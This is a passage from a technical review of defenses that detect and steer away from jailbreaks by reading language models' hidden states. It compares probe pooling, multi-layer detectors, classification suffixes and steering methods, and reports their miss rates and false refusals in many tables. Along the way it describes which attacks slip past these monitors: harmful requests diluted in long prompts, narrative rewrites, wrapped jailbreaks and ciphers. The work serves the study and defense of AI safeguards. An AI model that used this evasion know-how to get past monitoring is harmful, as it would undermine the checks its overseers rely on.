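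In an invented example, a prompt contains ten consecutive harmful tokens that score 5 each, and the remaining tokens, all harmless, score −1 each. The attention probe gives each harmful token a weight of exp(8), or about 2,981, and each harmless token a weight of 1. The trigger fires if s is above 0.

| Pooling method | 20 harmless tokens | 1,000 harmless tokens | 900,000 harmless tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
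| Average | 1.0 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 5.0 | 4.8 | −0.8 |
| MultiMax, one head | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Rolling window of ten | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness, because every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. A window of ten tokens reduces this risk, since a single high-scoring token can't raise the score much unless it gets most of the window's attention weight.

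The table gives Kramár and colleagues' main results in percent. They wrapped test requests in public jailbreaks, including GCG-style suffixes. For the narrative rewrites, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each attack into a story, and an automatic rater checked that the answer was still harmful. The last two rows show results for language models that read the prompt and judge it.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Jailbreaks missed | Narrative rewrites missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
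|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, linear | 99.1 | 0.5 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 63.3 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 35.9 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 29.3 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 44.8 | 30.5 |
| Rolling window | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 0.2 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 20.9 |

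The rolling-window probe caught 97% of the long attacks after training only on short prompts. Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data worked slightly better but raised the training cost 22-fold, because the hidden states of million-token prompts don't fit in the memory of the chips used for training. Without that added data, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts and missed 88% of the attacks, which is what dilution would cause. This contradicts Kramár and colleagues' statement that it raises too many alarms.

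The jailbreak column tests a held-out attack type, because the training data contain no jailbreaks. Switching from a linear probe with average pooling to an attention probe lowered the miss rate from 70.5% to 2.4%. Dilution probably explains part of this difference again, on a smaller scale, because a template can be many times longer than the request inside it. The attention probe also has an extra neural network that the linear one lacks, so the change in pooling may not account for the whole improvement.

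The attention and rolling-window probes missed plain short attacks more often (10.0% and 8.6%) than jailbreaks made from those same attacks. A jailbreak wrapper shouldn't make harm easier to detect, so the probes may be responding partly to the wrapper. The harmless test sets include ordinary traffic and innocent questions about security, but no harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, which would test this explanation.

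Every design that kept false alarms low missed many narrative rewrites. The rolling-window probe missed 42.5% of them, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Latent Guard also had difficulty detecting persuasion attacks, which rewrite the request too. Better pooling can detect a harmful passage diluted by harmless text, but it can't help much if no single passage looks harmful.

The threshold can hide this trade-off. One MultiMax variant, trained as an attention probe, missed 0.8% of the jailbreaks and 3.9% of the narrative rewrites, but it flagged 44% of long harmless prompts and 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold by minimizing a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. According to their main description, the data for this step contained no jailbreaks or long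 prompts, but an appendix lists validation sets for both. The rolling-window probe's overall test error is 2.64% by the same weighted measure, which does not reveal the 42.5%.

The plain attention probe and the rolling-window probe perform differently mainly when the test data differ from the training data. On 12 public classification datasets, with Gemma 2 9B as the model and the same kind of data in training and testing, the attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983 and the rolling-window probe 0.979. A developer who tested only on such data would have no reason to prefer the rolling window.

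Pooling takes very little computing time because the model has already produced the hidden states. The researchers estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model that reads the prompt again. They also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A prompt passes if the probe's score is very low, the trigger fires if the score is very high, and Flash classifies the prompts in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone. The researchers also report a combination that had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide, and they overlap for most of the settings compared.

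### Many-shot prompts

Many-shot attacks also produce long prompts, and Kramár and colleagues list them among the changes their probes should withstand. But their own long attacks hide one harmful request among harmless code, while a typical many-shot prompt consists mostly of harmful examples, with the real request at the end.

Dilution should therefore matter less. If nine-tenths of the tokens belong to examples of an assistant complying with bad requests, even a plain average will be high, as long as the probe scores each example as harmful. A rolling window can fire on any of the examples. Reading only the last token seems riskiest, because that token mostly reflects whether the model is about to comply, and the examples push the model towards compliance. The examples may also shift the hidden states inside the real request, because they come before it.

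An attacker could also fill the prompt with mild examples and keep the harmful part short. That would be much closer to the tests with code, where averaging and plain attention failed. False alarms would depend on how many legitimate users paste in long lists of harmful text, such as moderators who ask a model to sort abusive messages. These are inferences from how the probes work, and the 3.0% miss rate on long attacks doesn't measure them.

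### Sentinel: probes at several depths

A probe can also read several layers at the same token. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) presents a detector called Sentinel, based on the idea that different attacks disturb different layers.

One study first trained a small neural network at every layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts using the last token's hidden state. It then altered harmful prompts in 16 ways, for example by adding a persona, an unrelated sentence or a claim that the text was fictional. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, additions at the start of the prompt left detection strong in the early layers but weakened it sharply in the deep ones. Additions at the end mostly disrupted detection in the middle layers, and no single layer was enough to detect every variation.

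Sentinel uses a handful of layers whose failures differ. Liu and colleagues discard the layers with a low AUROC and rank the others. For each layer l, they collect the probe's scores on the altered prompts into a vector B_l. Going down the ranking, they keep a layer only if

cos(B_l, B_k) < τ for every layer k already kept

This rule keeps few neighbouring layers because they tend to make the same mistakes. For Llama 3.1 8B, it selected layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20. Sentinel joins the hidden states from these layers into one vector and trains a final small classifier on it.

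The training data are unusual for a jailbreak detector. The harmful examples are 1,000 sexual prompts from a collection derived from explicit images, and the harmless examples are 1,000 short descriptions of happy home life written by an OpenAI model. Liu and colleagues present the harmless descriptions as a control for wording, but the two sets differ in topic, tone and source as well as harm. The table compares the accuracy of the Llama 3.1 8B version with that of Llama Guard 3.

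| Benchmark | Contents | Sentinel | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | sexual prompts reworded to pass filters | 0.963 | 0.826 |
| I2P | prompts with nudity, violence, hate and self-harm | 0.965 | 0.518 |
| MMA | prompts altered to pass filters for sexual content | 0.976 | 0.610 |
| Labelled | tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text | 0.843 | 0.379 |

SneakyPrompt, I2P and MMA all come from research on image generators, so their prompts describe pictures, as the harmful training prompts do. High scores on them are better evidence of transfer to reworded sexual content than to jailbreaks of chat models. Sentinel raised no false alarms on any of the three benchmarks with any model (precision 1.000), so the harmless prompts must have been easy to tell apart from the harmful ones.

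Labelled is the hardest test for Sentinel, and its accuracy there is misleading. The precision, recall and accuracy that Liu and colleagues report imply that about 84.4% of the prompts in the set are harmful, so a detector that flagged every prompt would have an accuracy of 0.844. Sentinel's accuracy was between 0.837 and 0.845 across six models, and the same figures imply that it flagged between 91% and 100% of the harmless prompts. At a 1% false-positive rate, its recall was between 5% and 26%. JBShield (0.817) and HiddenDetect (0.739) had lower accuracy on this benchmark but may have been more selective.

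On a benchmark of jailbreaks and prompt injections, Sentinel scored 0.912, compared with 0.718 for JBShield and 0.667 for HiddenDetect. Liu and colleagues also describe this score as the share of the benchmark's prompts that the probes flagged. They don't report a false-positive rate with it, which matters because Sentinel flagged nearly every harmless prompt in Labelled. Sentinel also distinguished harmful from harmless multi-turn conversations with 97.0% accuracy, without further training.

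It's hard to say how much the extra layers contribute, because the benchmark results don't include a single-layer probe trained on the same data. Swapping the chosen layers for a less suitable group lowered accuracy only from 0.932 to 0.903. The choice of token mattered far more. Averaging over all tokens instead of reading the last one lowered accuracy on SneakyPrompt by about 0.6, to 0.332. An attack optimized against Sentinel still evaded it in a substantial share of cases.

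Sentinel adds about 50 milliseconds per prompt and fewer than 5 million parameters. Extracting the hidden states and training the classifier took about five minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model and 19 minutes for one with 72 billion.

### Which layer features survive a change of benchmark

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, provide the single-layer comparison that Sentinel lacks. They tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with about 1 to 70 billion parameters, on seven safety benchmarks. In each round they trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh, much like LODO.

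At every layer, Geometry-Lite turns the last token's hidden state into a margin, a number that is positive on the safe side of a boundary and negative on the unsafe side. One version of the margin compares distances to the two class averages:

m = ‖h − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖h − μ_safe‖

Geometry-Lite computes three versions of a margin at each layer, so each prompt has three profiles across the layers. One version uses the distance to the nearest training prompts in each class, and another uses a trained linear probe. Geometry-Lite summarizes each profile in 13 numbers and feeds all 39 to a logistic regression. Some of the numbers measure the margin's position, such as its final value or the share of layers on the unsafe side. Others measure how the margin changes from layer to layer, or the overall shape of the profile.

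The table gives the average AUROC over the nine models for each held-out benchmark. The two middle detectors score every layer with one kind of readout and combine the scores directly.

| Benchmark left out | Best single layer | Class averages, all layers | Trained probes, all layers | Geometry-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.754 | 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.763 |
| ToxicChat | 0.751 | 0.877 | 0.799 | 0.798 |
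| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.870 | 0.906 | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.832 | 0.937 | 0.871 | 0.862 |
| XSTest | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.996 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.965 | 0.990 |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.880 | 0.868 | 0.933 | 0.974 |
| Mean | 0.842 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.898 |

Reading more layers helped most on WildJailbreak, the row most relevant to jailbreaks. The size of that gain is uncertain, though, because WildJailbreak mixes plain and wrapped prompts. If most of the harmless prompts in the sample were plain, a detector could have reached 0.990 partly by recognizing wrappers. Reading more layers helped much less on BeaverTails, where all the detectors stayed below 0.77.

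Sim and Park then removed groups of features. Position features alone gave a mean AUROC of 0.898 on left-out benchmarks, the same as all 39 features. Layer-to-layer change alone gave 0.795 and shape alone 0.776. The features that carry over measure whether the prompt stays on the unsafe side through much of the model, and how far to that side it is. This is some evidence against detectors that rely mainly on movement between layers.

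The readout also mattered. The table shows each readout on its own, first on familiar benchmarks and then on BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF, which Sim and Park had picked in advance as the hardest. Each of these three was left out of training in turn.

| Readout | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | AUROC, hard benchmarks left out | Recall at 5% false positives, hard benchmarks left out |
|---|---|---|---|
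| Class averages | 0.883 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.942 | 0.789 | 20.2% |
| Trained probe | 0.950 | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

The readout that was worst on familiar data was best on the hard benchmarks. To find out why, Sim and Park measured how well each readout separates the two classes at a given layer:

S = |average safe margin − average unsafe margin| / √(variance of safe margins + variance of unsafe margins)

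For the trained probe, S in the late layers averaged 2.7 on the training benchmarks but kept only 43% of that value on left-out benchmarks and 31% on the hard ones. For the class averages, S started at about 1.0 but kept 95% of that value on the hard benchmarks. This is probably because a trained probe can give a large weight to any direction in which the training classes barely overlap, even if the difference between them is small and specific to those datasets. Class averages treat all directions alike, so a small difference has a small effect.

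All of these detectors miss most attacks on the hard benchmarks at a 5% false-positive rate. At a 1% false-positive rate on familiar data, Geometry-Lite's recall was 40.9%, compared with 34.1% for the best single layer. On the hard benchmarks, even when they were in the training data, the two were almost equal at 20.6% and 20.0%. Geometry-Lite needs no second pass through the model, but its nearest-neighbour readout requires storing the training prompts' hidden states for every layer and searching them for each new prompt. Removing that readout saves the storage and slightly improves results on the hard benchmarks.

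### Asking a question before reading

Wang and colleagues found that models could identify harmful prompts when asked, even though probes on the same prompts transferred badly. A developer can use this by adding a question after the user's message and reading the hidden state at the end of the question, just before the model answers.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested which part of such a question helps. They added a suffix of about 29 tokens that tells the model to begin its response by classifying the input as "malicious" or "benign". The probe is a logistic regression on the late-layer hidden state of the suffix's last token. The suffix never affects the user's answer, because the serving software can process it using the intermediate results stored while the model read the prompt, read the probe, and then discard the suffix. This adds 29 tokens of processing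 and a few megabytes of memory per prompt, however long the prompt is.

David and Fomin used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B with 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts. All the results come from LODO tests, as in Fomin's earlier study. David and Fomin ranked the malicious prompts from each of the nine datasets against the same pool of harmless prompts.

To separate the effects of the parts of the question, they wrote other suffixes of similar length. One stated an unrelated fact, another asked the model to read the message carefully, and a third asked for a classification into "A" or "B" without saying what the labels meant. The table gives averages calculated from the results for each of the nine datasets.

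| Model | Suffix | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 0.897 | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | read carefully | 0.893 | 21.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | A or B | 0.934 | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | malicious or benign | 0.936 | 50.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | none | 0.942 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | A or B | 0.953 | 34.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | malicious or benign | 0.947 | 34.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | none | 0.917 | 17.8% |
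| Gemma 4 12B | A or B | 0.944 | 35.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | malicious or benign | 0.949 | 42.0% |

The malicious/benign question raised AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama and 3.2 on Gemma, but by only 0.6 on Qwen, which started higher. It helped on 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. The meaningless labels did about as well on AUROC, and an equivalence test on Llama and Gemma put the two within two points of each other. Most of the improvement in ranking therefore seems to come from asking the model to classify, whatever the classes are called.

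A trigger needs a threshold, though, and the choice of labels affects recall at that threshold. On Llama, the A/B question had nearly the same AUROC as the malicious/benign one but less than half the recall at 1% false positives. Its recall was also lower than with no question. A suffix can improve the ranking of most attacks while leaving a few harmless prompts with very high scores, and those few determine the threshold. David and Fomin are cautious about the exact size of the difference because recall at such a strict threshold varies a lot, but the malicious/benign question beat A/B on all nine datasets for both Llama and Gemma.

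The benefit is uneven across individual datasets for the kinds of attack that matter here. Recall is again at 1% false positives, first without a suffix and then with the malicious/benign question.

| Dataset left out | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (role-play and similar jailbreaks) | 18.0% → 42.7% | 12.4% → 19.3% | 7.8% → 35.3% |
| Yanismiraoui (jailbreaks in several languages) | 15.9% → 52.5% | 15.2% → 15.6% | 17.9% → 27.5% |
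| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 4.9% → 31.6% | 14.9% → 0.5% | 2.2% → 3.8% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 24.2% → 44.8% | 31.0% → 47.2% | 16.8% → 62.0% |

On Llama, the question more than doubled recall on both jailbreak datasets, a large improvement for 29 tokens. The probe still missed about half or more of the jailbreaks on every model. On Qwen, the question nearly eliminated detection of password extraction. When one jailbreak dataset was left out of training, the other stayed in, so the jailbreak results don't test the probe on a wholly new attack family.

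David and Fomin offer a geometric explanation. They computed the difference of means between malicious and harmless prompts from all attack sources but one, then checked how well this direction, without any trained probe, ranked the malicious prompts from the remaining source. On Gemma, adding a suffix raised the AUROC from 0.74 to about 0.93. Without a suffix, the directions for different attack sources were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. A classification suffix raised the average to 0.90. In the simple model of jailbreak vectors discussed earlier, the suffix makes the part shared across sources much larger than the part specific to each source.

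The rise to 0.93 occurred with any suffix, including one that didn't ask for a classification, so it doesn't explain the advantage of asking a question. It also doesn't explain the results for Llama. Llama and Qwen already reached 0.93 and 0.96 on this test without a suffix, which left little room for improvement, yet the trained probe's AUROC rose more on Llama than on Gemma. David and Fomin take the result as a sign that a suffix helps most where the probe starts out weak. The direction and the trained probe evidently have different weaknesses on Llama.

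David and Fomin also added the suffixes to probes that pool over all tokens, including attention and max-based designs like those of Kramár and colleagues. Averaged over the suffixes, AUROC rose by 1.6 to 2.3 points on Llama, by 1.5 to 4.5 on Gemma and by less than one point on Qwen. The wording of the suffix mattered little in these probes. With attention pooling on Llama, AUROC was 0.928 without a suffix, 0.944 with the unrelated fact and 0.953 with the malicious/benign question, so the unrelated fact alone produced more than half of the question's gain.

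The suffix can overfit. In a preliminary test, suffix questions tailored to particular benchmarks did worse on other kinds of prompts, so David and Fomin recommend keeping the wording broad. They tested only single chat messages, and they treat using the suffix on multi-turn conversations or tool outputs as a conjecture.

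## From a trigger that fires to an attack that is blocked

A trigger only decides whether to intervene. The defense blocks an attack if the trigger fires and the steering then makes the model refuse. A new attack family can therefore get through in two ways. In a miss, the trigger doesn't fire and the model answers as if it had no defense. In a failed correction, the trigger fires, but the steered model still gives a harmful answer.

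### Separating misses from failed corrections

Consider only the attacks that succeed against the undefended model. Let R be the share of them on which the trigger fires, and let C be the share of those caught attacks that the steering turns into refusals. The defense then blocks a share R · C, and the ASR falls from A₀ to

A = A₀ (1 − R · C)

The table shows three invented defenses for a model with an undefended ASR of 60%.

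| Defense | R | C | Share blocked | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak trigger, strong steering | 50% | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| Strong trigger, weak steering | 100% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Both moderate | 71% | 71% | 50% | 30% |

All three defenses have the same attack success rate but need different fixes. Stronger steering would not help the defense with the weak trigger and would make its false alarms more damaging.

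A developer can tell whether the trigger or the steering failed by steering every attack prompt, whether or not the trigger fires. If nearly all the attacks then fail, the steering works, and the attacks that succeed with the trigger in place are the ones the trigger missed.

Multiplying a published recall by a published steering success rate gives only a rough estimate of the blocked share. Researchers usually measure recall on all attempts, while R covers only attacks that would have succeeded. Suppose 30 of 100 prompts succeed against the undefended model and the trigger fires on 77 of the 100. Anywhere from 0 to 23 of the 30 successes could be among the misses, so R could be anywhere from 23% to 100%. Steering may also work better on caught attacks than on missed ones, because attacks that resemble the training data are probably easier both to catch and to correct.

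### From an on/off switch to a graded push

The conditional steering method of Lee and colleagues, called CAST, is the origin of the trigger-and-steer design. It uses two vectors. The condition vector u comes from the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts, averaged over all tokens. The behaviour vector v comes from harmless instructions followed by either a typical refusal or a typical compliant opening. The trigger's score compares the hidden state h with its projection onto u:

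s = cos(h, proj_u h)

CAST uses a grid search to choose the layer, the threshold and which side of the threshold counts as firing. Once the trigger fires, CAST adds αv at every later step as the model writes its answer.

On Hermes 2 Pro, a model with little safety training, CAST raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.0% to 2.4%. If CAST didn't undo any existing refusals, it blocked 79% of the harmful prompts that the model had been answering, so R and C must both be at least 79%. These were plain harmful prompts from the same harm categories as the training data, so the result is weak evidence about jailbreaks.

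Later methods replace the switch with a correction that varies with the hidden state. *AdaSteer* (2025) adjusts the strength of the push for each prompt. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, compute the correction by multiplying the hidden state by a learned matrix Δ:

h′ = h + λΔh

They require Δh to be close to zero for harmless training prompts, by confining Δ to directions in which those prompts' hidden states hardly vary from zero. Within that limit, they fit Δ by regularized least squares so that Δh is close to the refusal vector v for malicious training prompts. Because every malicious prompt has the same target, the solution simplifies to

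Δh = (a · h) v

where a is a single fixed vector. AlphaSteer is therefore a linear probe whose score sets the strength of the steering. The score a · h is near 1 for malicious training prompts and near 0 for harmless ones. A wrapper that lowers the score weakens the push, and a negative score would push the model away from refusing.

A graded push like AlphaSteer's can do better or worse than a switch on a new attack. Suppose a switch applies the full push at scores of 0.5 or higher, while AlphaSteer applies a share of the push equal to the score. AlphaSteer would block an attack that scores 0.4 and needs 30% of the full push, but the switch would not fire. If an attack scores 0.6 and needs 80% of the push, the switch would block it, but AlphaSteer would apply only 60%.

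Sheng and colleagues compared these methods on seven attacks, each applied to 100 AdvBench requests. The table gives the share of attacks that failed, averaged over the seven individual results. For Llama, these averages differ from the published averages by up to three points. The last column is an always-on test with AlphaSteer's refusal vector.

| Model | No defense | CAST | AlphaSteer | Refusal vector on every prompt |
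|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 83% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 67% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25% | 73% | 98% | 99% |

Judging by the always-on column, the refusal vector can stop almost any of these attacks, so AlphaSteer's remaining failures are mostly due to low scores. The largest group of failures is on Llama, where 37% of cipher attacks got through. But the always-on test may overstate how often the vector causes a refusal. On Qwen, always-on steering cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 96% to 1%, while the model still answered 72% of XSTest's harmless questions. Some of the attacks counted as defended may therefore have produced garbled text instead of a refusal.

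With CAST on Qwen, 96% to 100% of GCG, PAIR and ReNeLLM attacks failed (ReNeLLM hides a request in a task such as improving code), but only 25% of attacks with a well-known persona prompt did, the same as without a defense. CAST also scored zero on maths problems with all three models, which Sheng and colleagues attribute to its trigger mistaking the problems for malicious prompts. If so, the trigger fired on harmless prompts and probably missed the persona prompt, so it was measuring something other than harm. One possible cause is the direction of the comparison. In Lee and colleagues' Hermes example, the trigger fires when s is below 0.048, and a rule like that could fire on any prompt with little relation to u.

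AlphaSteer caused almost no loss of performance on the harmless benchmarks. On Llama, GSM8K accuracy was 84% with AlphaSteer and 81% without it, and the share of XSTest questions answered fell from 92.4% to 91.2%. None of these experiments was designed to test held-out attacks, so the high averages don't show how AlphaSteer performs on a new attack family.

### When the trigger fires and the steering fails

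JBShield's steering has two parts. After its trigger fires, it adds the toxic concept at one layer and subtracts the jailbreak concept at another:

h_t′ = h_t + δ_t v_t

h_j′ = h_j − δ_j v_j

The strength δ_t is the average difference between harmful and harmless calibration prompts along v_t. The strength δ_j is the corresponding difference between jailbreak prompts and plain harmful requests along v_j.

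Zhang and colleagues tested this on nine attacks, most with 50 prompts each. They reused existing prompts for four attacks and generated new ones against the defended model for the other five. The table gives the average ASR.

| Model | No defense | JBShield |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | 69% | 3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 64% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% | 0.2% |

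JBShield reports that the mean attack success rate (ASR) fell from 61% to 2%, although the individual results average closer to 3%. These results are for known attacks, since JBShield used about 30 examples of each attack to calibrate both the trigger and the vector that the steering subtracts. The transfer test, which calibrated on one attack and tested on another, measured only detection, so JBShield's ASR on an unseen attack is unknown.

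An ablation on Mistral shows failed corrections most clearly. Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the steering at a time, and the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after each removal.

| Attack | No defense | Both parts | Only adding the toxic concept | Only subtracting the jailbreak concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzler | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 0% | 56% | 68% |
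| Jailbreaks shared by users | 56% | 24% | 32% | 38% |
| GCG | 92% | 36% | 20% | 20% |

JBShield detected every Puzzler prompt in the separate detection test on this model. With half of the steering missing, every Puzzler attack still succeeded, so detecting the attacks did not protect the model. The Puzzler success rates probably come from only 20 prompts, since they are all multiples of 5%. Against GCG, the full steering did worse than either half alone, but with 50 prompts per test this could be chance.

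If the reported accuracy is recall, the detection test implies that the trigger missed about 16% of users' jailbreaks. Even if all of those succeeded, they would explain only 16 of the remaining 24 points of ASR. The other 8 points would be failed corrections, but they amount to only four prompts.

The opposite happened with PAIR on Llama 3. Detection accuracy was 77%, yet the attack success rate fell from 30% to zero. The two tests used different prompts, but the attacks the trigger missed may also have been mainly ones that would have failed anyway.

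A defense can avoid most failed corrections by forcing the model to refuse. *AISA* (Song, Xie and Yin, 2026) averages the scores of linear probes on 16 attention heads and uses this average to adjust the model's score for each possible next token. Below an average of 0.4, the model answers normally. Between 0.4 and 0.85, AISA shifts the token scores gradually towards a fixed refusal sentence, and above 0.85 it forces that sentence. C is then close to 1 for high-scoring prompts, so the remaining harmful answers should come mostly from harmful prompts that score below 0.4 or in the middle range.

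On a Mistral 7B model without safety tuning, AISA lowered the average StrongReject score on HarmBench from 3.07 to 1.05. StrongReject rates how much an answer helps with a harmful request, here from 1 to 5. AISA's training data included nine jailbreak methods, and Song and colleagues tested on separate benchmarks but did not deliberately hold out any method. Because AISA forces a refusal when it fires, a false alarm blocks a harmless request. When Song and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.4 to 0.15 on Llama 3.1 8B, false refusals on XSTest rose from 14 to 47.

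### AlphaSteer on attacks missing from its training data

In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the held-out test that the AlphaSteer study lacked. They trained AlphaSteer on Mistral 7B with one attack, then added more attacks to the training data, and each time measured the StrongReject score on six attacks. The score is a percentage here, and lower is better. GPTFuzz mutates jailbreak templates written by people. TAP, like PAIR, uses a second language model to rewrite the request. In FewShot, a language model writes attack prompts from examples of earlier ones, so it isn't a many-shot attack.

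| Training attacks | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | FewShot | Mean over unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 63.3 | 74.7 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 65.5 | 40.6 | – |
| GCG | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 | 29.2 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 | 29.6 |
| All six | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 | – |

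After training on GCG alone, AlphaSteer lowered the GCG score by 86%. It also gave partial protection against all five unseen attacks, but lowered their mean score by only 45%, from 59.0 without a defense to 32.3.

The three means in the last column cover five, four and three attacks, so they aren't directly comparable. None of the three partial training sets included PAIR, TAP or FewShot. The mean for those three attacks fell from 32.8 to 30.8 to 29.6 as the training set grew, so each added attack helped against them by only one or two points. Adding AutoDAN to the training set lowered AutoDAN's own score by 34 points.

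Kirch and colleagues' probes also did much worse on attack methods left out of training. In AlphaSteer, the probe score sets how strongly the model is steered, so a low score on a new attack would explain the partial protection. The StrongReject score can't confirm this because it combines missed attacks with failed corrections.

### Training on simulated jailbreaks

Chen and colleagues train the defense on hidden states that act like jailbreaks, without collecting any jailbreak prompts. They start with the hidden states of plain harmful requests that the model refuses. They then search for directions that, when added at an early layer, cause a large and consistent change at a later layer. They also favor directions that differ from one another.

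Of 512 such directions, an average of 148 produced a harmful answer to a given request on Llama 3 8B, 185 on Qwen2.5 7B and 267 on Mistral 7B. If the added vector is too weak, the model still refuses, and if it is too strong, the model produces nonsense.

The defense learns a function f, a small neural network that gives refusal states a high value and other states a lower one. At run time, it moves the hidden state uphill in 20 small steps:

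h ← h + η∇f(h)

The gradient ∇f(h) gives both the direction and the size of each step, so different attacks can receive different corrections. Training penalizes any gradient at the hidden states of harmless prompts and rewards a large one at simulated jailbreaks. It alternates between finding simulated jailbreaks that the current defense barely moves and updating f to correct them. The defense has no separate trigger, so it misses an attack when the gradient is too small to change the answer.

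The table gives the mean StrongReject score over the same six attacks and false refusals on OR-Bench's harmless prompts. On Mistral, AlphaSteer's score on each attack is identical to its score after training on all six, so it had seen every attack in the test.

| Model | Score, no defense | Score, AlphaSteer | Score, simulated training | False refusals, no defense | False refusals, AlphaSteer | False refusals, simulated training |
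|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.9 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 7.4% | 24.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 1.7% | 25.6% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.6% | 25.5% | 23.3% |

On Mistral, simulated training did slightly better than AlphaSteer trained on the attacks used in the test. Chen and colleagues describe their attack success rates as mostly below 5%. These figures are StrongReject scores, and 10 of the 18 are below 5, with the highest at 7.1. Attacks optimized against the defended model were more effective than standard ones, but still far less effective than against the undefended model.

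The test is close to a strict held-out attack test, except that Chen and colleagues chose 20 steps after comparing several step counts on HarmBench attacks. More steps lowered the StrongReject score and raised false refusals on all three models, so this choice affected both results.

The main drawback is false refusals, which rose by 9 to 19 points. General ability fell less, by at most 4 points on the three capability tests (GSM8K with Qwen). False refusals may be more common on other borderline prompts, because the training data included 500 prompts from OR-Bench. The measured increase also depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used. With Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaSteer raised false refusals by 1.6 points on XSTest in Sheng and colleagues' study and by 20.9 points on OR-Bench in this one.

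To find out why simulated training works, Chen and colleagues measured how well the simulated states cover the region where real jailbreaks lie. For each attack family, they found the ten main directions of variation among the hidden states of real jailbreaks. A simulated state's coverage is the share of its squared length along those directions, the same kind of ratio Doda used for missed jailbreaks. They then averaged coverage over the 20 simulated states with the highest coverage for each family.

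On Llama 3, coverage rose for all six families during training as the StrongReject score fell. Without the search for hard-to-correct states, coverage stayed low and the defense improved less. A variant that searched only for states that make the model begin with a fixed agreeable phrase covered fewer families and stopped improving early. These comparisons are better evidence than the rising curves alone, since many things change together during training. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the coverage results prove what caused the improvement.

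The average uses only the 20 best states, so it can rise even if most simulated states are far from real jailbreaks. Harmless prompts would be a useful control, because some of the ten directions may reflect ordinary features of long prompts. Researchers need real examples of a family to measure its coverage, so a high value for known families doesn't guarantee coverage of a new one.

Ciphers are the most likely gap. Chen and colleagues say attacks in Base64 or other non-natural languages may produce hidden states that their added directions rarely reach, and none of the six attacks is a cipher.

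The neural network seems to contribute much less than the choice of training data. On Mistral, a one-step linear correction like AlphaSteer's scored 7.8 on PAIR, and the full method scored 6.3. The purpose of the comparison suggests that both versions were trained on simulated states. If so, simulated data would bring even a simple linear defense close to the best result.

### Preparing for a new attack family

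A developer who expects new attacks can recalibrate the trigger when examples appear, train it on simulated jailbreaks in advance, or rely on one trained only on plain harmful requests. The evidence for each approach comes from different models, attacks and metrics, so the table reports the measured results without ranking the approaches.

| Approach | Examples of the new family needed | Evidence | Main weakness |
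|---|---|---|---|
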